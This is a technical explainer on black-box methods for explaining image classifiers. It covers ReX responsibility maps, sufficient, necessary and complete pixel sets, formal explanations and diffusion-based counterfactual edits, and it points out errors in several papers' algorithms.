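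The smallest combination that keeps the label is C by itself, so ReX masks the other three and splits C. Suppose the label now returns only when the upper left and lower left parts of C are both visible. Each of these gets a responsibility of 1/2, and the two right-hand parts get 0. If ReX split the upper left part with the lower left one masked, no piece of it could restore the label. ReX therefore keeps the lower left part visible while it splits the upper left one, and then reverses their roles. The part that stays visible gains no extra responsibility.

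Dividing responsibility by area ranks pixels higher in the regions that were refined. A rectangle of 10,400 pixels with responsibility 1 contributes about 0.0001 to each pixel, while a fragment of 8 pixels with responsibility 1/2 contributes about 0.06. ReX does not refine A and B in this start, because by default it follows only the smallest successful combination. They may score higher in another start, where the random lines fall elsewhere.

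Some initial splits give almost no information about which pixels matter. If the decisive part of the picture lies in the middle, a central split can cut it into four pieces that must all be present for the classifier to give the label. All four superpixels then get the same responsibility, 1/4, so the scores don't distinguish between them, and ReX tries another split.

The photograph of a bus with a person in front of it shows why the averaging matters. After one start, the responsibility map was crude. With more starts, it had two distinct peaks, one on each side of the person. By 100 starts, the peak around the rear tyre clearly dominated, though the other remained.

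### An error in the printed algorithm

When the label needs two superpixels jointly, each gets 1/2 under the definition of responsibility, and the text of the 2026 paper gives the same value. The paper's pseudocode gives a different value because it sets a superpixel's responsibility to 1/(k+1). According to the accompanying text, k is the smallest number of superpixels masked in any altered image that keeps the label but would lose it if ReX masked this superpixel too.

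If the label needs two superpixels and nothing else, each is already decisive in the unmasked image, so k is 0 and both score 1. If the unmasked image doesn't count as an altered image, k is 1 and both score 1/2, as they should, but a superpixel that is enough by itself also scores 1/2 instead of 1.

| Superpixel | Definition | Printed formula, counting the unmasked image | Printed formula, not counting it |
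|---|---|---|---|
| The only one that matters | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Either of two that the label needs jointly | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C in the bus example | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A or B in the bus example | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The formula comes unchanged from the 2021 paper, where it was correct. That paper's definition of responsibility starts from the full image, and k is the number of other pixels that must be masked before a given pixel becomes decisive. The 2026 definition starts from the blank image, so k should be the number of other superpixels still visible. With that change, the formula gives every value in the "Definition" column.

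The pseudocode also omits the condition, stated only in the paper's text, that masking the superpixel must change the label. Without this condition, even D would score as high as C, so anyone who reimplements ReX from the pseudocode would get a different ranking from the one the paper describes.

### How many queries, and how long

Each split into s superpixels creates 2^s combinations, or 16 when s is 4. In an image of n pixels, one start takes fewer than n splits, because every split adds at least one region and regions cannot outnumber pixels. N starts therefore need at most 2^s × n × N queries, and revealing the ranked pixels adds at most n more. Chockler and colleagues write the bound as O(2^s·n·N), where O means "up to a constant factor". For a fixed s and N, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels.

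This count assumes that ReX splits each region only once per start. The pseudocode allows ReX to refine every successful combination, and since combinations overlap, it could split the same region many times. The default settings avoid this by following one combination at a time.

For a 224 by 224 image with 20 starts, the bound is about 16 million queries. A typical run should need far fewer. If each split narrows the search to a quarter of the area, seven splits reduce it from 50,176 pixels to under 10. At 14 queries per split, 20 starts would then take 1,960 queries. Revealing pixels one at a time might add 1,500 to 2,100 more, given the average size of ReX's sets on a ResNet50.

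Chockler and colleagues timed the tools on one Nvidia A40 graphics card. ReX and LIME each took about 4 seconds to produce a map, RISE about 10, and most gradient-based methods about 3. Grad-CAM was almost instantaneous because it needs little more than one call to the network. They then extracted a sufficient set from each tool's ranking by revealing pixels until the network gave the original label again. The total was about 6 seconds for ReX and about 4 for Grad-CAM, where extraction took longer because the ranking was noisier.

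The time also depends on the classifier. Kelly and Chockler, who used ReX's ranking to compute necessary and complete sets as well, needed about 6 seconds per image for two convolutional networks and about 16 for Swin_t, which has a different design. Researchers measured all these times by running the classifier on their own hardware, where the combinations from one split usually fit into a single batch. Someone who has to send several thousand separate queries to an online service could wait much longer, or pay for each one.

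### What the result guarantees

ReX guarantees that its set of pixels is sufficient on the chosen blank background, because it stops only when the classifier has returned the original label for exactly those pixels. The guarantee holds even if the ranking is bad, though a bad ranking makes the set larger.

ReX offers no such guarantee that its sets are minimal. If the ranking in the bus example put A first and C second, ReX would reveal A, fail to recover the label, then reveal C and stop. It would return {A, C}, although C alone is enough. Only the last pixel revealed is certain to matter, because the label was still missing before it. Sun and colleagues explained this in 2019, but the 2021 paper wrongly states that removing any pixel from its sets alters the classification. The 2026 paper returns to the weaker claim that the sets may not be minimal but come very close on real images.

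The direct evidence for that closeness is limited. Chockler and colleagues compared the 2021 algorithm with exact answers on images of 4 by 4 pixels and found it optimal in more than 96% of cases. An image that small has only 65,536 possible maskings, few enough to try them all, but an image of ordinary size has far too many. A check that takes fewer queries would be to hide each pixel of the final set in turn and discard it if the label stays the same. Each pass takes one query per pixel. If the classifier is non-monotonic, discarding one pixel can make unnecessary another that was needed earlier in the pass, so the passes have to continue until one of them discards nothing. At that point, removing any single pixel would change the label, though removing several at once might not.

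Sun and colleagues argue that some redundancy may be welcome, since psychologists have found that people prefer explanations with a little of it. That may be true when the purpose of an explanation is to communicate, but a superfluous pixel misleads an auditor who wants to know which pixels the classifier needs.

The refinement can also miss responsible pixels entirely, because it assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible superpixels. Chockler and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail when such pixels are surrounded by others of very low responsibility, especially in images manipulated to fool the classifier, but say they do not see this in practice.

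Non-monotonic behaviour, as in the ladybug photograph, could cause ReX to miss a sufficient patch. A superpixel that contained both a sufficient patch and pixels that spoil it would fail when shown alone. It might then get a low responsibility, and ReX would never split it and find the patch. This cannot happen on a monotonic classifier, because every superpixel that contains a sufficient patch is itself sufficient. Random starts help, since another split may separate the patch from the pixels that spoil it.

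### From software debugging to occluded buses

ReX grew out of statistical fault localisation, a method for finding bugs in software. Engineers run a program on many tests and record which statements each test executes. Statements that occur mostly in failing tests are the most suspicious, so engineers inspect them first. Sun and colleagues applied this method to images in DeepCover, a tool presented at a 2020 conference, by treating pixels as the statements and masked images as the tests. The *Background information* page in ReX's documentation lists their work as the first paper on ReX.

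DeepCover made 2,000 altered copies of an image by masking random pixels. It masked a larger share of pixels after a copy that kept the original label and a smaller share after one that lost it, which kept the two outcomes roughly balanced. For each pixel, it then recorded four counts, one for each combination of the pixel being visible or masked and the label being kept or lost.

One of the four formulas DeepCover used to turn these counts into a score is the Ochiai formula. It divides the number of copies that kept the label with the pixel visible by the square root of the product of two totals, the number of copies that kept the label and the number that showed the pixel. Suppose that 1,000 copies kept the label and 1,200 showed a certain pixel. The pixel scores 0.82 if 900 copies did both, and 0.55 if only 600 did. The paper's notation assigns the counts the other way round, which would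 rank the least relevant pixels highest, so readers have to swap "passing" and "failing".

DeepCover's last step, revealing ranked pixels until the label returns, is the same one ReX later used. Both methods need only the label, whereas RISE averages confidences. Using 200 copies instead of 2,000 enlarged DeepCover's sets by only 3% of the image on average.

Sun and colleagues tested DeepCover's ranking on 1,000 images into which they had pasted part of a red panda, and which the classifiers labelled "red panda". DeepCover found the panda most often. Its top-ranked pixels had an overlap of at least 0.5 with the panda in 76.7% of images, against 70.7% for Extremal, an earlier method that optimises a mask of fixed area, and 55.8% for RISE. But RISE outlined the panda more precisely when it found it, with an overlap of at least 0.7 in 25.7% of all images, against 9.8% for DeepCover.

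DeepCover was also tested on a face-recognition network that had been corrupted to misbehave whenever a small square appeared in the corner of the image. The 8% of pixels that DeepCover ranked highest matched the square's location, with an overlap of at least 0.5, in 80% of cases. On an ordinary photograph that a network had correctly labelled "cowboy hat", DeepCover selected the wearer's face instead of the hat.

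In 2021, Chockler and colleagues replaced random masking with the split-and-refine scheme. They focused mainly on partly hidden objects, such as the bus, where the evidence for the label lies in separate places. On these photographs, their new tool, DC-Causal, needed less than 13% of the pixels on average, against 37.8% for DeepCover. They also covered parts of ordinary photographs with artificial patches. More than 60% of DC-Causal's sets did not overlap the patch at all, which was 20% better than RISE, the next best tool. On the fully visible pandas, DC-Causal came a close third, so its advantage was specific to hidden objects.

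DC-Causal used 50 random starts, refined superpixels one at a time, and stopped splitting a superpixel when its height or width fell below a tenth of the image's. ReX refines down to 10 pixels and treats superpixels that are needed together for the label as a group, so it can follow evidence on both sides of an obstruction to a much finer scale.

### Several sufficient sets in one image

A single run of ReX returns one sufficient set of pixels. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), by Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, notes that this is the set with the highest responsibility, because ReX adds pixels in order of responsibility. A photograph often has other sufficient sets. In a picture of a starfish, Chockler and colleagues found four separate peaks in the responsibility map and extracted a different sufficient set from each.

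An image can in principle have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets. Because no minimal set can contain another, Sperner's theorem limits their number, which for 16 pixels is at most 12,870. An artificial classifier that assigns a label when at least half the pixels are green reaches this limit on an all-green image, since any eight pixels form a minimal sufficient set. For a large image of this type, no tool could list all the sets, and the list would be too long to read.

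*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) therefore introduces MultEX, a tool that looks for a few clearly different sets of pixels. MultEX starts from the same kind of responsibility map as ReX. It places a circular "searchlight" at a random position and queries the classifier with only the pixels inside the circle visible. If the label does not return, MultEX enlarges the circle a few times. If that fails too, it restores the original size and moves the circle towards an area with higher average responsibility.

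Once the label returns, the circle contains a sufficient set, usually along with many unneeded pixels. MultEX then masks the whole image and reveals the pixels inside the circle in ranked order until the label returns again. After several searches, it selects the largest group of sets that overlap by no more than a limit the user chooses. The search stops at local peaks because going straight to the highest peak would keep producing the same set.

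Chockler and colleagues tested MultEX on a ResNet50 with three standard collections of photographs, allowing no overlap between pixel sets. In one experiment, a set only had to produce the original label, while in another it also had to reach 90% of the original confidence.

| Collection | Images | Two or more sets, any confidence | Two or more sets, at least 90% of original confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
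| ImageNet | 3,923 | 92% | 48% |
| Pascal VOC | 1,449 | 80% | 36% |
| ECSSD | 1,000 | 84% | 45% |

Without the confidence requirement, MultEX most often found three sets per ImageNet image, and it found more than six in fewer than 2% of images. The true counts may be higher, because a random search can miss sets and MultEX looked for at most ten. It took an average of 15 seconds per image.

The drop in the last column is large. Many of the additional sets bring back the label only because every other class scores even lower on a mostly blank image. Whether they count as separate reasons for the label depends on the confidence required, so a count of sufficient sets means little unless the confidence threshold is given.

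An older tool, SAG, also finds several sets, but it needs gradients and accepts a set whenever the original class's score reaches a threshold, even if another class scores higher. With the threshold at 0.9, SAG found two or more sets in 30% of the ImageNet images, compared with 48% for MultEX. With the threshold near zero, SAG reported more sets than MultEX, but the original class was the top class for only 2% of them.

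The ResNet50 labelled one photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MultEX found three sets of pixels for that label. Two included part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. The third was a piece of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A user who saw only one of the first two would have no reason to suspect a problem. The third set shows that this network can return "racket" with no racket visible, but not that it relied on the shorts in the full photograph. Testing that would require masking only the shorts.

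## Which pixels are enough, which are needed, and what do the rest do?

The test for a sufficient pixel set keeps those pixels and masks the rest. Masking only the tennis player's shorts would do the reverse, testing whether the shorts are needed. Kelly and Chockler combine the two tests and then add the classifier's confidence, which neither test uses.

### Necessary and complete sets

A set of pixels is necessary if masking it in the full image changes the label and masking any smaller part of it does not. A set is complete if the label stays the same when everything else is masked and changes when the set itself is masked, and if no smaller part of the set meets both conditions.

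In the bus example, either C alone or A and B together give the label "bus". The necessary sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, and these are the actual causes of the label in the full image. Both sets are also complete, because each contains C, which is enough for the label alone. The set {A, B} is enough too, but it is not necessary, because C still gives the label when A and B are removed.

A necessary set can be smaller than a complete one. Suppose the classifier returned "bus" only when regions A and B were both visible. Masking either one would remove the label, so {A} and {B} would each be necessary, but only {A, B} would be complete. Now suppose the classifier returned "bus" whenever A and B were both visible or C and D were both visible. Masking one region from each pair would remove the label, but a complete set would need three regions, such as A, B and C. A and B would be enough to produce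 the label, and masking all three would remove it because D is not enough on its own. Photographs with several separate sufficient sets, which MultEX found to be common, should therefore tend to have larger complete sets.

Kelly and Chockler write that a necessary set always exists, because the whole image qualifies if no smaller set of pixels does. This is guaranteed only if the classifier gives the fully masked image a different label. If a brain scan is still classified as "no tumour" when masked entirely in black, it may have no necessary set, and therefore no complete set.

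### When extra pixels remove the label

If a classifier is monotonic, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. If they shared none, masking the necessary set would have to change the label, but it would also have to leave the label unchanged because the whole sufficient set would still be visible.

This rule fails for the ladybug photograph, where adding a few pixels to a sufficient set changed the label to "eft". If we mask everything except the sufficient set and those extra pixels, the label becomes "eft", so the masked pixels contain a necessary set that shares no pixel with the sufficient set. Someone who saw only the sufficient set would see none of this necessary set, although the label depends on it too.

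The same thing happens in the variant of the bus example in which the classifier returns "truck" when only C and D are visible:

| Kind of set | Original bus example | "Truck" variant |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient on a blank background | {C}, {A, B} | {C}, {A, B} |
| Sufficient under every masking | {C}, {A, B} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Necessary | {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |
| Complete | {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |

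In the variant, {C} is still enough on a blank background. But {A, B} is now necessary, because masking A and B leaves C and D, and {A, B} has no region in common with {C}. Sufficient and necessary sets overlap again if a sufficient set has to keep the label under every masking, as in the second row. Kelly and Chockler prove that such sufficient sets share a pixel with every necessary set, whether or not the classifier is monotonic.

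The variant also reveals a mistake in one of their lemmas. The lemma states that any set that is sufficient on several backgrounds, including the blank one, is contained in some minimal sufficient set for the blank background alone, but the inclusion is reversed. A set that is sufficient on all those backgrounds is sufficient on the blank one, so it must contain a minimal sufficient set for the blank one, possibly with extra pixels. For example, {A, C} is sufficient under every masking and contains {C}, but it is not contained in {C} or {A, B}.

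*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2024) contains a similar overlap result for numerical outputs instead of labels. There, a set of features is sufficient if keeping it and averaging the output over replacement values for the other features gives a result within a tolerance ε of the original output. A set is necessary if removing it brings the output within ε of a baseline, the average output when no feature is known. A sufficient set is "super sufficient" if every set that contains it is also sufficient.

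A super sufficient set must overlap every necessary set if ε is less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline. If the two sets did not overlap, removing the necessary one would leave an output within ε of both values, which is impossible because they are more than 2ε apart. This kind of necessity is a stricter condition than a change of label, because a small drop in confidence can let another class overtake the original one while the output is still far above the baseline.

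### Confidence and adjustment pixels

As the MultEX results showed, a sufficient set of pixels can get the same label as the full image but with little confidence. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a ResNet50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, and gave the sufficient set they extracted from it the same label with a confidence of 0.04.

They therefore define δ-confident sets, which must reach at least δ times the original confidence. δ is normally between 0 and 1. For the washbasin, a δ of 0.5 requires a confidence of 0.3, and a δ of 1 requires 0.6. A δ-complete set is a complete set that meets this threshold.

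A 1-complete set gives exactly the same confidence as the original image, though the software accepts a match to four decimal places by default. Adjustment pixels are those that must be added to a δ-complete set to make it 1-complete. A complete set with extra pixels is no longer minimal in the ordinary sense, so minimality has to take the confidence requirement into account.

The δ-complete set for the washbasin had a confidence of 0.757, higher than that of the whole photograph. Adding the adjustment pixels lowered it to 0.6, although the network also labelled those pixels "washbasin" on their own. So confidence is not monotonic either, and pixels that favour a class on their own can lower the confidence in that class when added to other pixels.

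One search procedure used 82% of the washbasin image to restore the original confidence, but this has not been proven to be the minimum. The procedure starts from the δ-complete set and adds pixels until the confidence matches the original. If the confidence is too high, it adds the pixels with the lowest responsibility first, and if it is too low, those with the highest.

A much smaller set may have come close to 0.6. The confidence rose from 0.04 to 0.757 as the search added pixels to the sufficient set, so it either passed near 0.6 or jumped over it. A set from that stage might not have been complete, since the classifier might still have labelled the rest of the photograph "washbasin". Even so, the 82% could depend heavily on the order of the pixels and on the requirement that four decimals match.

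### A search with two images

To find a complete set, the program starts with ReX's ranking of the pixels by responsibility and two images, one blank and one a copy of the original. It goes through the pixels in ranked order, and at each step it reveals one in the blank image, masks the same one in the copy, and queries the classifier on both images. It stops when the classifier gives the revealed pixels the original label with enough confidence and gives the copy a different label.

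Suppose the ranking for the bus is C, A, B, D. When the program reveals C, the classifier returns "bus" for C alone, but also for the copy, which still shows A, B and D. The program then moves A from the copy to the revealed regions. A and C together still give "bus", but the copy, which now shows only B and D, no longer does. The program has found the complete set {A, C} in four queries.

Like ReX's sufficient sets, the result always passes the tests but may not be minimal. If D came second in the ranking, for example, the program would return {A, C, D}. Kelly and Chockler say the algorithm approximates complete sets that work under every masking. But it tries only two images per step, so it doesn't show whether the set works under other maskings of the same photograph.

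Their algorithm is also more lenient than their definition. Under the definition, both the label for the revealed pixels alone and the new label after masking must reach δ times the original confidence, but the algorithm checks only the first. In one example, MobileNet, a small convolutional network, mislabelled a photograph "ox" with a confidence of 0.29. With the complete set masked, it returned "moped" with a confidence of 0.13. That is less than half of 0.29, so the set fails the definition at both values of δ that they report results for, 1 and 0.5. The algorithm's version is probably more useful, because a weak new label is still evidence that the old one depended on the masked pixels.

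### How much of an image each set takes

Kelly and Chockler ran these searches on a ResNet50, a MobileNet and a Swin_t, using photographs from ImageNet, Pascal VOC and ECSSD. With ReX's ranking, sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image. The 1-complete sets averaged about 53% of the image, with an average standard deviation of about 14,000 pixels, or 28% of the image.

A sufficient set can thus explain the label while leaving out most of what determines the confidence. This matters when people act on the confidence, for instance by sending every case below a threshold to a human reviewer. A reviewer shown only 4% of the pixels would learn little about why the case fell below the threshold.

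Of the three networks, ResNet50 needed the fewest pixels for both sufficient and δ-complete sets, while MobileNet needed far more than the other two for sufficient sets. Lowering δ from 1 to 0.5 made the δ-complete sets smaller and the adjustment sets larger, as one would expect if the adjustment pixels supply the confidence that the δ-complete set lacks.

The same searches work with any tool that ranks pixels:

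| Ranking from | Average sufficient set | Average 1-complete set |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% of the image | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin_t | 59% |

A good ranking makes a large difference to the sufficient sets but very little to the 1-complete ones, because there is less to gain from choosing the right pixels first when more than half the image has to be visible anyway. Grad-CAM's large sufficient sets on Swin_t were also close to δ-complete, so their size partly reflects how much of the relevant evidence they included before the label returned.

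### The label that remains

After the complete set is masked, the classifier still returns a label for the rest of the image, which Kelly and Chockler call the inverse classification. The ladybug's label changed to "leaf beetle" and the washbasin's to "toilet seat". The ResNet50 labelled a colobus monkey a "guenon", another kind of monkey, after a set of pixels around the muzzle was masked.

ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy of categories, so we can count the steps between the original label and the one that remains. The distances were generally modest, with a maximum of 24 steps, and followed a similar pattern for all three networks. The most extreme case for MobileNet on Pascal VOC was the mislabelled "ox" that became a "moped". MobileNet labelled its adjustment pixels "picket fence". Kelly and Chockler suggest that the original mistake may explain this odd behaviour.

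They conclude from the colobus that the network is "clearly relying" on the muzzle to tell it from other monkeys. The evidence for this photograph is fairly good, because the set produces "colobus" by itself and the label changes without it. But this is only one photograph, and the search does not guarantee that every pixel in the set matters. A useful comparison would be to mask the same number of pixels at random and see which labels remain. If those were also close relatives of the original, the short distances would reflect the network's general tendency to confuse similar classes more than anything particular to complete sets.

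Complete sets can also be used to edit other images. Kelly and colleagues edited scans that a classifier had labelled as healthy, using pixel values from scans it had labelled as diseased. When the edited scan had to stay close to the original, values from complete sets changed the label more often than values from sufficient sets.

### Guarantees from logic

Researchers who apply formal logic to classifiers have developed a similar pair of definitions. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives them for any classifier with a fixed list of features. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to produce a different label while all the other features keep theirs.

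If each region of the bus is a feature that is either visible or masked, the abductive explanations are {C} and {A, B}, and the contrastive ones are {A, C} and {B, C}. Each abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares a region with every contrastive one, and vice versa. This relation, called hitting-set duality, holds for any classifier, so a full list of one kind determines the other without further queries. It fails for sets that are sufficient only on a blank background. In the "truck" variant, for example, {C} shares no region with the contrastive explanation {A, B}.

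Kelly and Chockler prove that sets of pixels that are sufficient in all possible contexts are the same as abductive explanations. This holds if the contexts include every value a pixel can take, not just its original value and the masking value.

Another lemma in the preprint equates contrastive explanations with sets that are sufficient on a single blank background. This is wrong for the original photograph, where {C} is sufficient for "bus" but is not a contrastive explanation, because masking C doesn't change the label. The lemma does hold when the blank image is the one being explained, because revealing C is then a minimal change that alters the output. The photograph's contrastive explanations are its necessary sets, and one of the preprint's captions uses the two terms as synonyms. This match assumes that each pixel has only one masked value. If a pixel can take any colour, changing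 a smaller set may be enough to change the label.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) qualifies Kelly and Chockler's point that computing such guarantees efficiently requires a monotonic or linear model. It explains that the guarantee itself is monotonic, even if the classifier is not. If a set of features guarantees the label whatever the others do, adding a feature to the set cannot break the guarantee. A program can therefore drop features one at a time, and when it can drop no more, the set is minimal. Each check is still difficult, because it has to cover an enormous number of possible images. If the label only has to hold with a certain probability, such as 95%, this method no longer ensures a minimal set, because adding a feature can lower the probability.

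*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) makes the checks feasible for some image networks by calculating bounds on the output for a whole range of images at once. Its minimal explanations for a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits averaged 114 of the 784 pixels and took 34 seconds each. It also produced explanations for a larger network trained on small colour photographs, but these were not provably minimal. The method doesn't require either network to be monotonic, but it does need their weights.

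The guarantee also covers only slight changes to the remaining pixels, of at most 0.05 in the digit tests. A sufficient pixel set keeps the label even when the rest of the picture is hidden, so the sizes of the two kinds of pixel set are not comparable. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) narrow the guarantee further, to whether slight changes could turn the label into one particular alternative, such as a stop sign into a 60 kph sign.

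Ignatiev and colleagues extend guarantees to explanations of what would change the label. A contrastive explanation guarantees only that at least one altered input gets a new label. Their formal counterfactual explanation also gives the new values and a "support", a list of features that must keep their old values. Together these guarantee the new label, whatever values the remaining features take.

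The "truck" variant shows why the support matters. Masking A and B turns "bus" into "truck", but if D is masked as well, only C is visible and the label is "bus" again. The formal counterfactual is to mask A and B and keep D visible. The classifier then does not return "bus", whether C is visible or masked. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the features to be changed are the same as in a contrastive explanation. They add the guarantee that the original label does not return while the support is kept fixed. To compute the counterfactual, they find an altered input with a new label, then look for an abductive explanation of that label that includes all the changed features. The other features in that explanation form the support.

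They tested this on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features each. For small neural networks, the median explanation changed one feature and required 17 others to stay fixed. In 22% of cases the guarantee covered only the single altered input, and a better choice of altered input reduced this to 12%. The method has to translate every parameter of a network into equations for a solver, and these networks had at most 1,121 parameters, compared with roughly 25 million in a ResNet50.

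Someone with black-box access to an image classifier cannot get such a guarantee, but can check for the same weakness. After masking a necessary set, they can hide further pixels at random and count how often the original label comes back.

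## How can an edited image show what would have changed the label?

Masking a necessary pixel set changes the label, but the new label is whichever one the classifier assigns to the remaining pixels. A doctor who asks why a scan was labeled "healthy" and not "diseased" wants to know what would have made the label "diseased". A counterfactual image is close to the original but gets the other label, so the difference between the two images is one change that would have been enough to produce that label.

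### Trading distance against the new label

The idea comes from decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling a rejected loan applicant, for example, that the bank refused because their income was £30,000 and would have agreed at £45,000. To find such a statement, they search for an altered input x′ that solves:

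min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input x′, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired output, the second penalises changing the input, and λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

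Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, and the output always equals the input. We want an output of 1, and d is the size of the change. With λ at 1, the best x′ is 0.5, because any further change would increase the distance term more than it reduced the error term. With λ at 10, the best x′ is 0.95, and with λ at 100, it is 0.995.

The result depends heavily on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues tested a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and an entrance exam. When they added up squared differences, the search set the race variable to 0.3, although it could only be 0 or 1. They preferred to add up absolute differences, each divided by how much that variable typically varies. This tends to change only a few variables, and in their examples it never changed the earlier grades. They still had to force the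 race variable to be 0 or 1.

### Why the nearest image is usually noise

This search has far more variables to change in an image. Suppose a classifier's score for a class is a weighted sum of the image's colour values, and moving one value across its whole range shifts the score by 0.01. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each by 1/255 of its range shifts the score by about 5.9, though nobody would see the difference. Changing 590 values across their whole range has the same effect on the score but is easy to see. The invisible edit is 255 times closer to the original, measured by squared differences.

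Measured by absolute differences, these two edits are equally close, so invisible changes are no longer preferred in this example. If the weights vary, this measure favours changing only the few most influential colour values, which might not form anything a person would recognise. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the same kind of edit can change their labels too.

An adversarial example is an image with a tiny change that makes a classifier return a wrong label. Wachter and colleagues noticed that programs for making these images already solved almost the same problem as finding a counterfactual, and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". But they suspected that such images lie just outside the space of real images. They argued that a counterfactual has to come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as being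 close to the original. They concluded that counterfactuals could not reliably explain image classifiers without further research.

An adversarial example is an edit that really changes the classifier's label. But a doctor who sees two identical-looking scans with different labels learns only that the classifier is fragile.

The usual remedy is to require the edited image to be realistic. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an extra condition that images like x′ must have at least a minimum probability among real images of the target class. Nobody can calculate that probability for photographs, so most methods rely on a generator, a separate model that learned from many examples what such images look like.

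A generator can still change the label by adding imperceptible noise. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, trained one with a penalty for differing from the original image, and it began to add such noise because this changed the label while keeping the penalty low. They replaced the penalty with one that ties distances between images to distances between the classifier's internal features.

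### Editing with a text-to-image model

*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduced TIME, an early method that needs only queries to the classifier. TIME uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, so they can make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, in this case guided by the description.

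Stable Diffusion has no word for "what this classifier calls smiling", so TIME teaches it one:

1. Collect the images that the classifier was trained on. Teach the diffusion model a new word for their general look, such as a centred face, without using any labels.
2. Query the classifier on these images and sort them by the label it returns. For each class, teach the model another new word from the images in that class.
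3. Take the image to be explained and run the diffusion process backwards, adding noise under a description that contains the word for its current class. Stop partway, so that much of the image survives.
4. Remove the noise again under a description that contains the word for the target class, while steering away from the current class.
5. Query the classifier on the result. If the label has not changed, try again with more noise or stronger steering.

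Jeanneret and colleagues used up to four settings per image, so each explanation needs very few queries once the training images have labels. But the method needs those images or similar ones, which an outsider may not have.

In tests on photographs of celebrities' faces, TIME changed the output of a smile classifier in 97.1% of cases, about as often as two methods that use gradients. It changed the output of an age classifier in 89.9% of cases, compared with at least 95% for the gradient methods. Its age edits also changed more of the face, and a face-verification test still recognised the person in 79.3% of them, compared with at least 95% for the gradient methods. TIME took at most about 45 seconds per edit, while the gradient methods took 62 and 163 seconds.

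The amount of noise works much like λ in the original formula. In a test on 1,000 faces, the mildest setting changed the label for 30% and the strongest for 95%, but average similarity to the original face fell from 0.90 to 0.63.

TIME did much worse on driving scenes, where a classifier decided whether a car should stop or move forward. It changed the label in 81.8% of cases, but altered most of the scene to do so. In one example, it removed the red lights and added motion blur. Jeanneret and colleagues still see such images as useful for debugging, but when so much of the scene changes, it is unclear which changes affected the label.

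Edits that look good can also fail to show which features the classifier uses. The classifier affects the words TIME learns only through how it sorts the training images. Suppose one smile classifier relies on the mouth and another on the cheeks, but they sort those images identically. TIME would learn the same words for both and propose the same edits. The final query would show whether each edit changed the label, but not whether the mouth or the cheeks were responsible.

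### What newer methods need from the classifier

"Black box" has two meanings in this literature. Wachter and colleagues meant a system whose workings the affected person cannot follow. In the other sense, a black-box method is one that needs only to query the system. Their method does not meet this second definition because its search uses an optimiser that follows gradients, and they credited the search's efficiency to the availability of gradients in neural networks.

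Most methods built on diffusion models also use gradients. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace these methods back to DiME, which repeatedly works out a clean version of a noisy image and computes the classifier's gradient on it. FastDiME saves time by estimating the clean image in one step. ACE first makes an adversarial example, then uses a diffusion model to turn the adversarial noise into a meaningful change. MaskDiME uses the gradient to choose which regions to edit. FiRe edits the image repeatedly at a single noise level and stops once the classifier's confidence in the target class is high enough. It made 1,000 edited faces in just over six minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME, but it needs the gradient at every step.

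CounterFlow, from Sevellec and colleagues, trains a network to change an image directly from one class to another. It pairs each training image with a similar one that the classifier puts in the target class. An extra penalty pushes the results towards the target label, and training with it requires gradients through the classifier. The trained network edits images without using the classifier, so a user has to run the classifier on each result to check whether the label changed.

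Chowdhury and colleagues' method, Mirror-CFE, uses the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. It treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror and moves the image's features in a straight line towards their reflection on the other side. A generator turns points along the line into pictures, so the user can watch the image change gradually. The method requires access to the features, the weights of the final layer and gradients during training.

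In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build a classifier for concepts such as "smiling" into the generator. Their method, C-VCE, therefore edits images according to what this built-in classifier labels as smiling, which may differ from what someone else's deployed system labels as smiling.

Other methods imitate the classifier. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) introduce SCE, which trains a second network to reproduce the classifier's outputs with smoother gradients, then uses those gradients instead of the classifier's to guide the edits. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, combine this idea with a large ready-made generator and edit images of up to 1024 by 1024 pixels. They describe their aim as explaining black-box predictions,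 but their second network copies the classifier's architecture, which an outsider may not know. Someone who can only query the classifier could train a network with a different architecture, but it might match the classifier less closely.

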